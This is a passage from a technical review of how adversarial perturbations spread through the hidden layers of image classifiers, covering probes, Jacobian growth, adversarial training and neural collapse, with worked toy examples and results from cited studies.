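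Hidden layers can also help an attack on the output. *LAFEAT* (2021) found that gradient-based attacks on defended networks succeeded in fewer steps when they used hidden-layer features. Those features would be of little help if weaknesses in hidden layers were unrelated to weaknesses in the output, so the layers seem to be only partly decoupled, at least in defended networks.

### Why probes and neighbours disagree

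The probes' predictions on ResNet152 changed only near the output, while nearest-neighbour studies found a gradual change that often started much earlier. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental setup. Asadi and colleagues, for example, used a perturbation limit almost ten times as large as the one in the probe experiment, and a much shallower network.

Attack strength can't be the only reason. On CIFAR-10, Pócoš and colleagues used PGD changes about as large as those in the probe experiment, and the neighbours still switched to the predicted class after several layers. But their network is so small that a point several layers in may already be close to the output. The network's proximity scores changed mostly in the last few layers, which agrees fairly well with the probes.

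The two kinds of measure can also give different results for the same activation. A distance depends on movement in every direction, while a probe's output depends only on movement in the directions it learned to use. Suppose a layer has two values, $x$ and $y$. Images of class A have $x=0$ and $y$ anywhere from 0 to 5. Images of class B have $x=1$ and $y$ anywhere from 4 to 10. A probe that predicts B whenever $x>0.5$ classifies all these images correctly.

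Suppose an attack moves an image of class A to $(0.2,\,8)$. The probe still assigns it to A, because $x$ is below 0.5. But the nearest image of class A is at $(0,5)$, about 3 units away, while an image of class B at $(1,8)$ is 0.8 away. The nearest neighbours all belong to B, so the neighbour ratio is 0. The opposite can also happen, as in the two-unit example from the comparison of attacks, where the readout's prediction changed but the nearest neighbours still belonged to the original class.

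A probe's result also depends on how researchers trained it, so a second probe trained on the same layer could change which layer is identified as the crossing layer. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, Wang and Cullina (2026) take a broader approach by assessing how useful a layer's features would be for building a robust classifier. They first reduce the dimension of the features with a random linear projection, because these feature spaces are usually much larger than the input space.

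### Vision transformers and CLIP

All of the probe results above come from convolutional networks. I found no study from 2025 or later that trains class probes throughout a vision transformer or CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions) and records the layer at which the probes' predictions change under attack. The available evidence on transformers is indirect.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also combined probes on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. As in ResNet152, the combination stayed somewhat accurate under attacks too strong for the last layer alone. This suggests that the correct class can still be read from some of the transformer's hidden layers when its output is attacked, but it doesn't show which ones. Ghose's attack on early layers also worked on vision transformers, so a displacement in those layers can carry through to the output.

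*Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, a preliminary project led by Poupart and Kerboua, trained probes on CLIP to detect simple concepts such as colours and shapes. It used a small collection of fruit and vegetable photographs and a classifier built on CLIP's image encoder. In the main example, a repeated version of FGSM made the classifier label a lemon as a tomato. In layer 11, the last layer, the "ovaloid" concept gradually disappeared and "sphere" appeared, while the response to "sphere" in layers 0 and 6 did not change. When the attack changed the label from lemon to banana, the response to "yellow", which fits both fruits, stayed the same at all three layers.

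This resembles the late change in ResNet152, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a few images, and the probes for "sphere" were also less reliable in early layers on ordinary photographs, so they may have missed an earlier change. Poupart and Kerboua were not fully confident that the probes measured the intended concepts.

A late signal has also appeared in a language model. In *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, Sapenov and Sapenov (2026) measured how unevenly each layer of a fine-tuned BERT, a transformer for text, responds to small changes in different directions. The response was unusually uneven for attacked texts at layer 12, the last one, but not at layers 1 to 9. Three families of attack gave the same pattern, and the signal was absent without fine-tuning. The measure doesn't identify a class, so an attacked text could have approached the wrong class earlier without producing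 this signal.

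## How a perturbation grows from layer to layer

Neighbour counts and probes locate an altered image's activation among the classes. Another way to study its path is to subtract the original image's activation at each layer and follow the difference. At the input, this difference is the perturbation, which is tiny, but by the end of the network it is large enough to change the label. How early an example crosses into the other class should depend on how much each layer enlarges the difference and how far the activation has to move.

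### One matrix per layer

Let $h_l$ be the original image's activation at layer $l$ and $\delta_l$ the difference that the attack causes there, so that $\delta_0$ is the change to the pixels. Then

$$\delta_l=f_l(h_{l-1}+\delta_{l-1})-f_l(h_{l-1})\approx J_l\,\delta_{l-1}$$

$J_l$ is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. Like replacing a curve with its tangent, the approximation works well for small differences. Applying it at one layer after another gives

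$$\delta_l\approx J_l\,J_{l-1}\cdots J_1\,\delta_0$$

In a fully connected layer with weights $W_l$, the Jacobian is $D_lW_l$, where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the nonlinear function at each unit. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. The rule is therefore exact in a ReLU network as long as the perturbation doesn't switch any unit on or off. If it does, averaging the whole product of Jacobians along the straight line from the original image to the altered one gives the exact difference.

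The same rule describes what a gradient attack rewards. In a network with $L$ hidden layers, the perturbation changes the score difference between the predicted class $p$ and the original class $o$ by about

$$(w_p-w_o)\cdot J_L\cdots J_1\,\delta_0$$

where $w_p$ and $w_o$ are the readout weights. FGSM and PGD raise the loss, which mostly means raising a score difference like this one. The length of $\delta_l$ at the hidden layers doesn't appear in the expression. An attack can succeed with small differences at most layers, provided that the later layers turn them in the right direction.

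### Worst-case growth

A matrix stretches some vectors more than others. Applying it to every vector of length 1 produces an ellipsoid whose half-axis lengths are the matrix's singular values. The largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, also called the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so in a plain ReLU network

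$$\|\delta_l\|_2\le\sigma_{\max}(W_l)\cdots\sigma_{\max}(W_1)\,\|\delta_0\|_2$$

The product is a Lipschitz constant, meaning a number $K$ such that two inputs a distance $d$ apart never produce activations more than $Kd$ apart. Unlike the Jacobian rule, this holds for perturbations of any size. But it gives only an upper limit, because it assumes that the difference arrives at every layer in the direction that layer stretches most.

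For example, a first layer might triple $x$ and halve $y$, and a second layer might halve $x$ and triple $y$. Both have a spectral norm of 3, so the bound allows the difference to grow ninefold. But together the two layers multiply every vector by 1.5, so the bound is six times too high.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this bound to argue that perturbations grow or shrink depending on each layer's spectral norm, which is only partly right. A layer with a norm below 1 always shrinks the difference, but a layer with a norm above 1 may still shrink the particular difference that reaches it. *Energy-Efficient Stochastic Computing (SC) Neural Networks for Internet of Things Devices* (2025) calculates the product of norms for noise in low-power hardware. In the worst case, noise that enters at the first layer could be hundreds of times larger at the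 output, while noise that enters at later layers can grow much less.

A Lipschitz constant can therefore rule out an early crossing but can't predict one. Suppose two class centres are 10 units apart at layer 2, and the bound limits how far the perturbation can move an activation there to 3 units. An activation that started at its own class centre can't yet be halfway to the other. A bound of 300 units would be too loose to rule out a crossing.

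### Growth near a decision boundary

The actual growth depends on the image, because the Jacobians do. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, measured this dependence with a tool from the study of chaotic systems, treating the layers as steps in time. If $\Lambda_1(x)$ is the largest singular value of the whole product of Jacobians for image $x$, the exponent is

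$$\lambda_1(x)=\frac{1}{L}\ln\Lambda_1(x)$$

A positive exponent means that small differences grow on average along at least one direction, and a negative one means that they all shrink. An exponent of 0.1 over 16 layers corresponds to about fivefold growth.

Storm and colleagues first trained fully connected networks to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. In narrow networks, the large exponents formed ridges along the boundary between the two classes. The total growth $L\lambda_1$ on these ridges levelled off with depth in deep networks. They explain that training only has to turn the typical gap between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary into an output difference of about one. The second singular value was below 1 and kept falling with depth, so the network stretched one direction and squeezed the other.

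If image classifiers behave the same way, a deeper network spreads roughly the same total growth over more layers. Its adversarial examples would tend to cross to the wrong class at a similar fraction of the depth rather than at the same layer number.

Storm and colleagues also trained an MNIST network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units to 98.88% accuracy. The exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters, and test images with larger exponents were more often misclassified. They then computed the exponent for images along an attack that changed a 9 into a 4. It started small, rose near the boundary and fell on the other side.

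A Jacobian calculated only at the original image can therefore greatly underestimate the growth of an attack that reaches the boundary. The fall on the far side of the boundary suggests that extra pixel changes matter less once the image is well inside the wrong class. Both points may apply only to fairly narrow networks, because in the circle problem the ridges faded as the layers became wider, and the growth became nearly the same for every input.

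### Adversarial changes and random noise

The singular values also explain why random noise of the same size is usually harmless. Suppose each layer of a network has 100 units, and every layer doubles a difference along one particular direction and halves it along the other 99. The table compares a difference that points entirely along the doubled direction with a random difference of the same initial length.

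| Layer | Difference along the doubled direction | Random difference (typical length) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.60 |

A random vector in 100 dimensions has about a tenth of its length along any one direction. The noise shrinks at first because the layers halve nearly all of it, then grows once the doubled part dominates. Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, normally takes images with 268,203 values, so noise has only about 1/500 of its length along one direction and stays much smaller than the adversarial perturbation. Real layers have many stretched directions, and these don't line up perfectly from one layer to the next.

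Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the contrast in Inception v3. At each layer they divided the size of the difference by the size of the original activation, using L1 norms:

$$E_l=\frac{\|f_l(x')-f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image and $f_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$. Liao and colleagues averaged the results over 30 images from an iterated FGSM attack that could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. At the top layer, the adversarial perturbation caused a much larger difference than Gaussian noise did. They call this growth the error amplification effect.

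They came across it while trying to clean adversarial images with a second network. The table shows the results for attacks with the same limit of 16. The attacks were not designed to counter the cleaning, so the accuracies are little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

| Cleaning method | L1 distance from the original image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
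| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder trained on pixels | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-Net trained on pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The U-Net removed more than 60% of the pixel difference, but accuracy didn't improve. The remaining difference grew through the layers until it was almost as large as the one the uncleaned image produced. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error but gave better accuracy. Liao and colleagues then trained the U-Net to match the classifier's logits for the original image, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. Its output was farther from the original in pixels than the adversarial image was, but the difference at the top layer was close to that from random noise. As in the noise control of Pócoš and colleagues, the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

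Noise that starts inside the network can also fade. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) added Gaussian noise to one layer at a time of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. The noise had 10% of the length of that layer's input, and its effect decreased rapidly in the layers above. According to *Predicting the success of Gradient Descent for a particular Dataset-Architecture-Initialization (DAI)* (2021), noise fades more as training continues, while the signal from real data lines up with the directions of larger singular values. If so, training gives the network a few directions in which it responds strongly, and an attack can exploit them.

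*Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) tested small networks with 20 units per hidden layer and found that noise reduced accuracy more when it entered at an earlier layer. With only 20 units, random noise has about 22% of its length along any one direction, so a sizeable part of it can lie along the directions that later layers amplify. This may explain why the result differs from the one for VGG-19, though the VGG-19 experiment measured the size of the noise rather than accuracy.

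### Steady growth or a few large steps

Measurements suggest that a perturbation grows by different factors at different layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared attacked images with harmlessly transformed ones in 12 combinations of dataset and network. It measured how much the difference grew from one layer to the next, after adjusting for each layer's width. Attacked images much more often exceeded the growth seen under harmless changes, and the largest single step often accounted for most of the total.

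Steinberg and Munro's ResNet-18 measurements also show uneven growth. The average deviation mostly rose with depth, but it fell between the 512 values before the readout and the ten logits. The pattern was similar with cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance, so a change in the overall length of the activations can't be the main cause.

The last measurement is taken at the network's final output, a single predicted class. Any two different classes are equally far apart in this measure, so the deviation there is the same for every successful attack. The Carlini and Wagner examples therefore had to reach the same deviation as the others at that point, however little they had moved before, and their late jump is partly a result of how deviation is measured.

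Some processing steps shrink the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies a system that fits a small network to each image and classifies the fitted parameters instead of the pixels. The fitting step weakened the perturbation before it reached the classifier. Classifiers that worked directly on the images were much more sensitive, and attacks tended to be more successful when the perturbation was amplified more.

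### Growth compared with the distance between classes

A difference of 5 units is large if the two class centres are 8 units apart and very small if they are 80 apart. The classes also move further apart with depth. If the difference and the distance between the classes both double at every layer, the example gets no closer to the wrong class in relative terms.

A simple model takes this into account. Let $d_l$ be the distance between the centres of the original and predicted classes at layer $l$, and $u_l$ the direction from the original centre to the predicted one, as a vector of length 1. The relative progress is

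$$r_l=\frac{\delta_l\cdot u_l}{d_l}$$

It is 0 when the difference contains no movement toward the predicted class and 1 when that movement covers the full distance between the centres. An image that started at its own class centre crosses at about $r_l=0.5$. Now let $r_l$ grow by a constant factor $g$ per layer, so that $r_l=r_0g^l$. These are the values for $g=1.5$ and two different starting points:

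| Layer | Start at 0.05 | Start at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.25 | **0.51** |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 6 | **0.57** | 1.14 |

The example crosses at layer 6 if it starts at 0.05 and at layer 4 if it starts at 0.10. The factor of 1.5 is growth relative to the distance between the classes. It could arise if movement toward the predicted class grows by a factor of 1.8 per layer while the distance between the classes grows by a factor of 1.2.

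In general, the crossing layer is the first whole number at or above $\ln(0.5/r_0)/\ln g$. Doubling the initial progress makes the crossing happen $\ln 2/\ln g$ layers earlier, which is 1.7 layers when $g$ is 1.5 and 3.8 layers when $g$ is 1.2. A larger perturbation should therefore move the crossing by the most layers in networks where relative growth is slow.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the image sits at its class centre, that both classes have the same spread, that the crossing happens at the halfway point, and that the growth factor is the same at every layer. The concentrated growth in *A Few Large Shifts* contradicts the last assumption. If most of the growth happens in one step, the crossing will tend to happen there too, and doubling the initial progress may not change the crossing layer. Values well above 0.5 are also doubtful,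 since growth probably levels off beyond the boundary.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, compared how far an attack moves an image with the gap between classes. They plotted clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images on a t-SNE map at each layer. A clean image and its attacked version count as overlapping if they are closer together than the clean image is to the nearest clean image of another class. The score is the share of pairs that overlap, so it falls from 1 toward 0 as more attacked images move farther than that distance.

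The experiments used two networks: WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 convolutional layers, and DENSER, which has 10 convolutional layers and was designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The attack was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One variant limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 0.5, and the other limited its L-infinity norm to 8/255.

In both networks, the score was close to 1 in the first layers. In WRN-28-10, it dropped most in the last of three groups of blocks, reaching almost zero after that group's first block for L-infinity examples and after its second for L2 examples. In DENSER, the L2 examples stayed close to their originals for longer. Their score fell below 0.4 only at the last convolution, compared with the 23rd of 28 convolutions in WRN-28-10.

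Valentim and colleagues observe that L-infinity examples deteriorate earlier, but the L-infinity limit also allows larger changes. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the change has an L2 size of 1.74, about three and a half times the limit for the L2 attack. The relative-progress model would predict an earlier crossing from that difference alone.

Under the L-infinity attack, DENSER's score fell sharply at an early convolution, recovered to nearly 1 and then dropped to zero. The layers in between may have shrunk the difference relative to the gaps between classes, although t-SNE could also have produced the dip by arranging one layer's map differently. Valentim and colleagues used a single trained copy of each network. When they retrained the models, they couldn't reproduce the original WRN-28-10's results, so where the drops occur may depend on how a network was trained.

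Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, studied many altered versions of each image instead of single differences. They made 50 versions of each of 100 ImageNet photographs, using FGSM from random starting points with a limit of 8/255. The 50 activations from one photograph form a cloud at each stage of a ResNet50, and the team examined how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds of different photographs.

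Their measure is *manifold capacity*. With $P$ clouds in $N$ dimensions, it is the largest ratio $P/N$ at which a flat boundary can still separate the two groups in most random divisions of the clouds. Capacity reaches its maximum of 2 when every cloud is a single point, and its lower limit for clouds of 50 points is 0.04. Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change what a flat boundary can separate, so capacity avoids the problem of arbitrary scale. They also calculated the clouds' width as $R\sqrt{D}$, where $R$ is a cloud's effective radius and $D$ its effective number of dimensions. Wider clouds lower the capacity.

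The clouds widened as they passed through the standard ResNet50, but adversarial training kept their width roughly stable. When Dapello and colleagues repeated the test with random changes of the same L-infinity size, the effects were generally weaker, but the differences between networks were largely the same. One therefore can't tell an attack from random noise by cloud width alone.

A network can have wide clouds and still be relatively robust. The researchers also studied VOneResNet50, which begins with a model of the primate visual cortex that adds random noise to its own activations. Its clouds expanded too, yet it was more robust than the standard network. The noise gives even an unaltered photograph a different activation each time. Just after the noise, the capacity for clean photographs was already down to 0.13, and weak attacks hardly reduced it further. A displacement is apparently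 less harmful when it stays within a spread that the later layers have learned to handle.

In a separate test, the researchers grouped the images by class and attacked them with PGD. In the last hidden layer, the representations within each class spread out more, and the class centres pointed in more similar directions. Both changes can make the classes harder to separate. The relative-progress model includes neither, because it measures movement against fixed centres of clean classes.

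### Growth that leads to no class

A large displacement does not necessarily point toward another class. The ratios that Dong and colleagues calculated measure distance from the original class and closeness to the target separately, but the length of $\delta_l$ combines them.

A later layer can also turn sideways movement into movement toward the wrong class. Suppose a layer has two values, the class centres are at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and an attack has moved an activation from the first centre to $(0.1,\,2)$, so its relative progress is 0.025. If the next layer maps $(x,y)$ to $(x+1.5y,\;0.1y)$, the class centres stay where they are, but the activation moves to $(3.1,\,0.2)$. Its relative progress rises to 0.775, although its distance from the first centre grows by only 55%.

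The constant-growth model can't represent this, because progress at one layer depends on the whole difference at the layer before, including the part that wasn't yet pointing toward the predicted class. A measure of length would show moderate growth at both layers but not the crossing between them. This is one way the neighbours or a probe's output could change suddenly while the difference grows smoothly.

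The dip that Steinberg and Munro reported at the logits could be an example of movement that never affects the output. A linear map from 512 values to 10 discards at least 502 directions. If much of the adversarial difference lay in those directions while the differences between real images mostly did not, the relative deviation would fall at this step.

In a University of Bologna master's thesis, *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Rezaei (2026) split each hidden-layer activation into components along the singular directions of a layer's weights. The *tail energy* is the sum of the squared components along the last 100 directions, which the weights pass on most weakly. Rezaei tested how well tail energy separates attacked from clean CIFAR-100 images in two wide residual networks without adversarial training. The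 table gives the AUROC in per cent, where 50 is chance. The first two attacks are versions of PGD, FAB-T searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square changes square patches without using gradients.

| Network and layer | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, layer 2 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 50.1 | 62.8 |
| WRN-28-10, layer 7 | 88.7 | 96.1 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
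| WRN-28-10, layer 28 | 100.0 | 43.0 | 31.1 | 27.7 |
| WRN-70-16, layer 2 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| WRN-70-16, layer 18 | 91.1 | 99.0 | 56.4 | 52.8 |
| WRN-70-16, layer 70 | 100.0 | 48.4 | 34.0 | 34.6 |

By layer 7 of a 28-layer network and layer 18 of a 70-layer one, the two PGD attacks had clearly increased the activations' energy in directions the layer hardly transmits. Some of the growth at these depths may therefore have little effect on the output, although a residual network's shortcut connections can carry it past the layer. FAB-T stayed near chance, as expected from an attack that makes small changes.

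The last layer's figures need a different explanation. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so the last layer's 100 tail directions may well be all the directions that affect the logits. Tail energy there would then partly reflect the network's confidence. That fits Rezaei's finding that APGD-CE produced extremely confident errors in these networks, while the other three attacks mostly lowered confidence.

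A perturbation that grows in a hidden layer can cause errors even if it isn't aimed at a particular class. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) searches for one pattern of pixel changes that a hidden layer's Jacobian strongly amplifies across many images. Patterns built from only 64 images changed the network's answer for more than 60% of 50,000 images. The method maximises the displacement at the chosen layer, and the later layers determine the resulting class.

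*Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) decoded ResNet-101's activations under an FGSM attack back into pictures. It held constant the details of the original image that the layer ignores, so the pictures showed only what the attack had changed. Over the layers, the representation moved gradually toward the attack's target. Measuring only how far the activations had moved would not have shown this direction.

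## Networks trained for robustness

If something about a network's weights determines how early an adversarial example reaches the wrong class, different training should change the depth at which it crosses. Adversarial training is the usual way to test this. It replaces each training image with the worst altered version that an attack can find, and looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}J_\theta(x+\delta,\,l)\Big]$$

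PGD approximates the maximum inside the brackets, and ordinary training handles the minimum outside them. The architecture and dataset stay the same, so comparing a robust network with an ordinary one involves fewer confounding differences than comparing two architectures.

### Comparing clean and attacked images

Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared standard and adversarially trained networks using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it for one layer, put the activations of $n$ clean images in the rows of a matrix $X$ and those of their attacked versions in the rows of $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. Then

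$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix $XX^\top$ lists how similar each pair of clean images is, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the attacked ones. CKA is the cosine between these two lists. It equals 1 when the attacked images have the same arrangement as the clean ones, apart from a rotation or an overall change of scale, so the arbitrary scale of a layer has no effect.

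Cianfarani and colleagues used a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and ResNet-50 on two small subsets of ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. In the standard networks, clean and attacked images stayed very similar through the early layers (up to the first third of the network on the ImageNet subsets). The similarity then fell to nearly zero by the last layer. In the adversarially trained networks, it stayed high until about the last ten layers. They count each convolution, normalisation step and activation function as a layer, so ten layers contain only a few convolutions.

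CKA measures only how much the arrangement of the images changes, so this result may not mean that the shift happens later in robust networks. If an attack made the network classify every cat as a dog, every dog as a frog, and so on through all ten classes, images that started in the same class would still end up together. CKA could then stay close to 1 even though the network misclassified every image. It falls when images from one class scatter into several others.

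The averages also include images on which the attack failed. The robust CIFAR-10 network still classified 44.2% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 0% for the standard network. Those 44.2% aren't adversarial examples for the robust network, so there is no reason to expect their activations to reach another class. Some of the extra similarity must come from them, and CKA computed only on the misclassified images might show an earlier divergence.

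Adversarial training also changed how the networks represented clean images. In the standard networks, each layer's representations mostly resembled those of nearby layers, while in the robust networks even distant layers had similar representations. Representations in the robust networks had little similarity to those in the standard networks. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images fell from 94.9% to 87.6% with adversarial training.

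### Training only some layers adversarially

In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) intervened more directly. They trained a whole network on CIFAR-10, froze either its early or its late layers, reset the others to random weights and retrained those. This let them use adversarial training for one part of the network and standard training for the other. As a control, they also retrained the reset layers with the same method used for the frozen ones, because retraining alone can affect robustness.

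The table shows results for an adversarially trained ResNet whose early layers were kept while the remaining layers were given standard training. The network has four stages of convolutions. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Layers kept from the adversarially trained network | Loss under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 0.0% |
| Through stage 1 | 19.8 | 1.4% |
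| Through stage 2 | 10.7 | 12.5% |
| Through stage 3 | 6.8 | 29.3% |
| All | 1.6 | 48.4% |

Accuracy barely changes at first, but keeping the robust first stage cuts the loss from 38 to about 20. Bakiskan and colleagues prefer the loss because accuracy is the same whether a network is 51% or 99% sure of a wrong answer. A loss of 38 means that the leading wrong class's logit is roughly 38 above the correct one's, so the attack has gone very far past the boundary. This lead also depends on the scale of the logits, so it isn't a pure measure of distance.

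The contrast between single layers is much larger. When the researchers gave only the first convolution of an adversarially trained ResNet standard training and froze the rest, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 48.4% to 13.4%. Retraining that convolution adversarially gave 46.8%, so resetting the layer did little harm by itself. Giving only the final readout standard training lowered accuracy to 45.1%. On a VGG network that started at 42.5%, accuracy fell to 12.0% with standard training of the first convolution and to 38.5% with standard training of the readout.

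But a frozen layer can't adapt to its new neighbouring layers, and training order has a large effect. The accuracies below, from the appendix of Bakiskan and colleagues, are for the same ResNet split after stage 2, roughly halfway through its convolutions.

| Part with adversarial training | Trained first, then frozen | Trained second, to fit the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Early half | 12.5% | 29.8% |
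| Late half | 0.0% | 17.5% |

The early half contributes more in both columns, but a late half trained second can partly make up for the weakness of a standard early half. When only stage 1 was frozen after standard training, adversarially training all the layers above it still reached 43.1%. When the frozen part extended into stage 3, the layers above it stopped learning and the network guessed at random. Bakiskan and colleagues suspect that the perturbation had by then grown too large for the later layers to handle.

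They checked this by dividing the length of the perturbation by the length of the clean activation at each layer, much as Liao and colleagues did. The gap between the standard and the adversarially trained network grew quickly in the early layers and more slowly afterwards. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences in the tables mean little, but the falls from 48.4% to 13.4% in the ResNet and from 42.5% to 12.0% in the VGG are hard to attribute to chance.

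*A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a mathematical reason why early layers matter. If they are robust and sufficiently connected to the rest of the network, the later layers and the whole network can be robust as a result. The connection is essential, because a robust first stage on its own gave the ResNet only 1.4% accuracy.

How much of a network's robustness belongs to each layer also depends on what one lets the later layers do. Wang and Cullina point out that an earlier method of assigning vulnerability to layers treated any injective feature extractor, meaning one that never gives two images the same activation, as perfectly robust. In principle, later layers could undo whatever such an extractor did. In the partial training experiments, however, real later layers compensated for a standard first stage but not for a standard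 first half.

### Where attacked images land after neural collapse

If training continues long after a network classifies every training image correctly, the last hidden layer tends toward a very regular arrangement called neural collapse. It has four parts:

1. All activations from one class shrink toward their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. For $C$ classes, the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$.
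3. The readout weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The class means form a simplex, which for three classes is an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, any two means are about 96 degrees apart.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked networks in this state. They trained a VGG and a ResNet18 for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, then ran PGD with a limit of 8/255 on the training images. In the standard networks, the attacked CIFAR-10 images showed a regular structure when grouped by predicted class, but not when grouped by correct class. Each predicted group's average activation pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that wrong class, although its length varied from class to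 class. Gaussian noise of comparable size hardly disturbed the original arrangement.

An untargeted attack sends many more examples to some classes than to others, so they also ran a targeted one that pushed each class's examples toward the next class in the list. CKA can miss this kind of orderly swap. All the attacks succeeded, and the class means of the attacked examples were again nearly equally spaced in angle. The individual activations were more spread out than clean ones. Pócoš and colleagues found something similar in their MNIST networks, where PGD examples moved close to the predicted class without mixing with it completely.

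In adversarially trained networks, the clean training images and the attacked ones each formed a simplex, and the two simplices coincided. The attacked activations were more spread around their means but stayed with the correct class. These networks had learned to classify every attacked training image correctly, so none was an adversarial example for them, which makes the result less surprising. On test images, standard networks don't collapse in the same way, and adversarially trained networks collapsed even less.

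TRADES, a different method of robust training, gave another outcome. It minimises

$$J(x,l)+\beta\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where KL measures how much the predicted probabilities for the clean and attacked images differ, and $\beta$ was 6. Networks trained this way fitted the training data but did not form simplices, and their activations were about ten times less collapsed than under ordinary adversarial training. A robust network therefore doesn't need neural collapse.

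Su and colleagues then followed the collapse through the layers. In the early layers of the standard networks, attacked images were as tightly grouped by their correct class as clean ones, but this grouping disappeared in later layers. A classifier that chose the nearest clean class mean at an early layer still labelled about 40% of attacked images correctly, while the full network labelled none correctly. The early layers of adversarially trained networks did worse on this test, possibly because an attack on a robust network can't rely on strong amplification in the later layers, so it disturbs simpler features that early layers already detect. Su and colleagues warn that the results for the two kinds of network are not directly comparable, because PGD attacked each network separately and produced different images.

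### Activations that drift without causing errors

Ismalej and colleagues asked whether a network's accuracy under attack indicates how stable its activations are. They adversarially trained 45 small MNIST networks, one for each combination of three single-step attacks, five perturbation budgets and three random starts, and trained three more without a defence. The attacks were FGSM, a version that scales the gradient to a fixed L2 length, and a weaker L-infinity attack that changes most pixels by less than $\epsilon$.

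Three measures compared clean and attacked images in the last hidden layer. The first was how far an attack moved each image, divided by the typical distance between two clean images. The second was the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the clean and attacked activations as two distributions. The third was the share of attacked images that still had their own clean version among the ten nearest clean images.

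A network can look robust in a standard accuracy test while its hidden activations move considerably under attack. At the largest budget, networks trained on the weaker L-infinity attack lost only 17.3 percentage points of accuracy under that attack, compared with 32.6 for FGSM-trained networks under FGSM. But averaged over all three attacks, the L-infinity networks' activations moved the most, by 0.233 of the typical distance, and only 30% of attacked images kept their clean version nearby.

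Most of the disagreement comes from how the networks were tested. At equal $\epsilon$, the weaker attack's perturbations were only about a quarter as long as FGSM's in L2 norm. When every network was tested against FGSM at the largest budget, the FGSM-trained networks classified 53.3% of images correctly, the L2-trained ones 48.5% and the L-infinity-trained ones 19.2%. The geometric measures give the same order, from most to least stable.

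Activation movement and lost accuracy still don't change in proportion. Under that FGSM attack, activations moved by 0.414 in undefended networks, 0.300 in the L-infinity-trained ones and 0.206 in the FGSM-trained ones. The L-infinity-trained networks thus achieved over half of the FGSM-trained networks' reduction in movement, but only about a quarter of their reduction in lost accuracy. A defended network's activations did not move more than an undefended one's in any comparison.

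A shift within the correct class doesn't reduce accuracy. An altered 3 can move away from its clean version but remain surrounded by other 3s, so it fails the neighbour test even though the network classifies it correctly. The measured drift also depends on the space used. Ismalej and colleagues first reduced the 64 activation values to three coordinates with M-PHATE, a method for visualising how data change. At the second-largest budget, 25% of FGSM images in undefended networks kept their clean version nearby in those three coordinates, compared with 87% in the original activations. These measurements cover only the last hidden layer, so they can't show when the drift began.

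### Separating the classes at every layer

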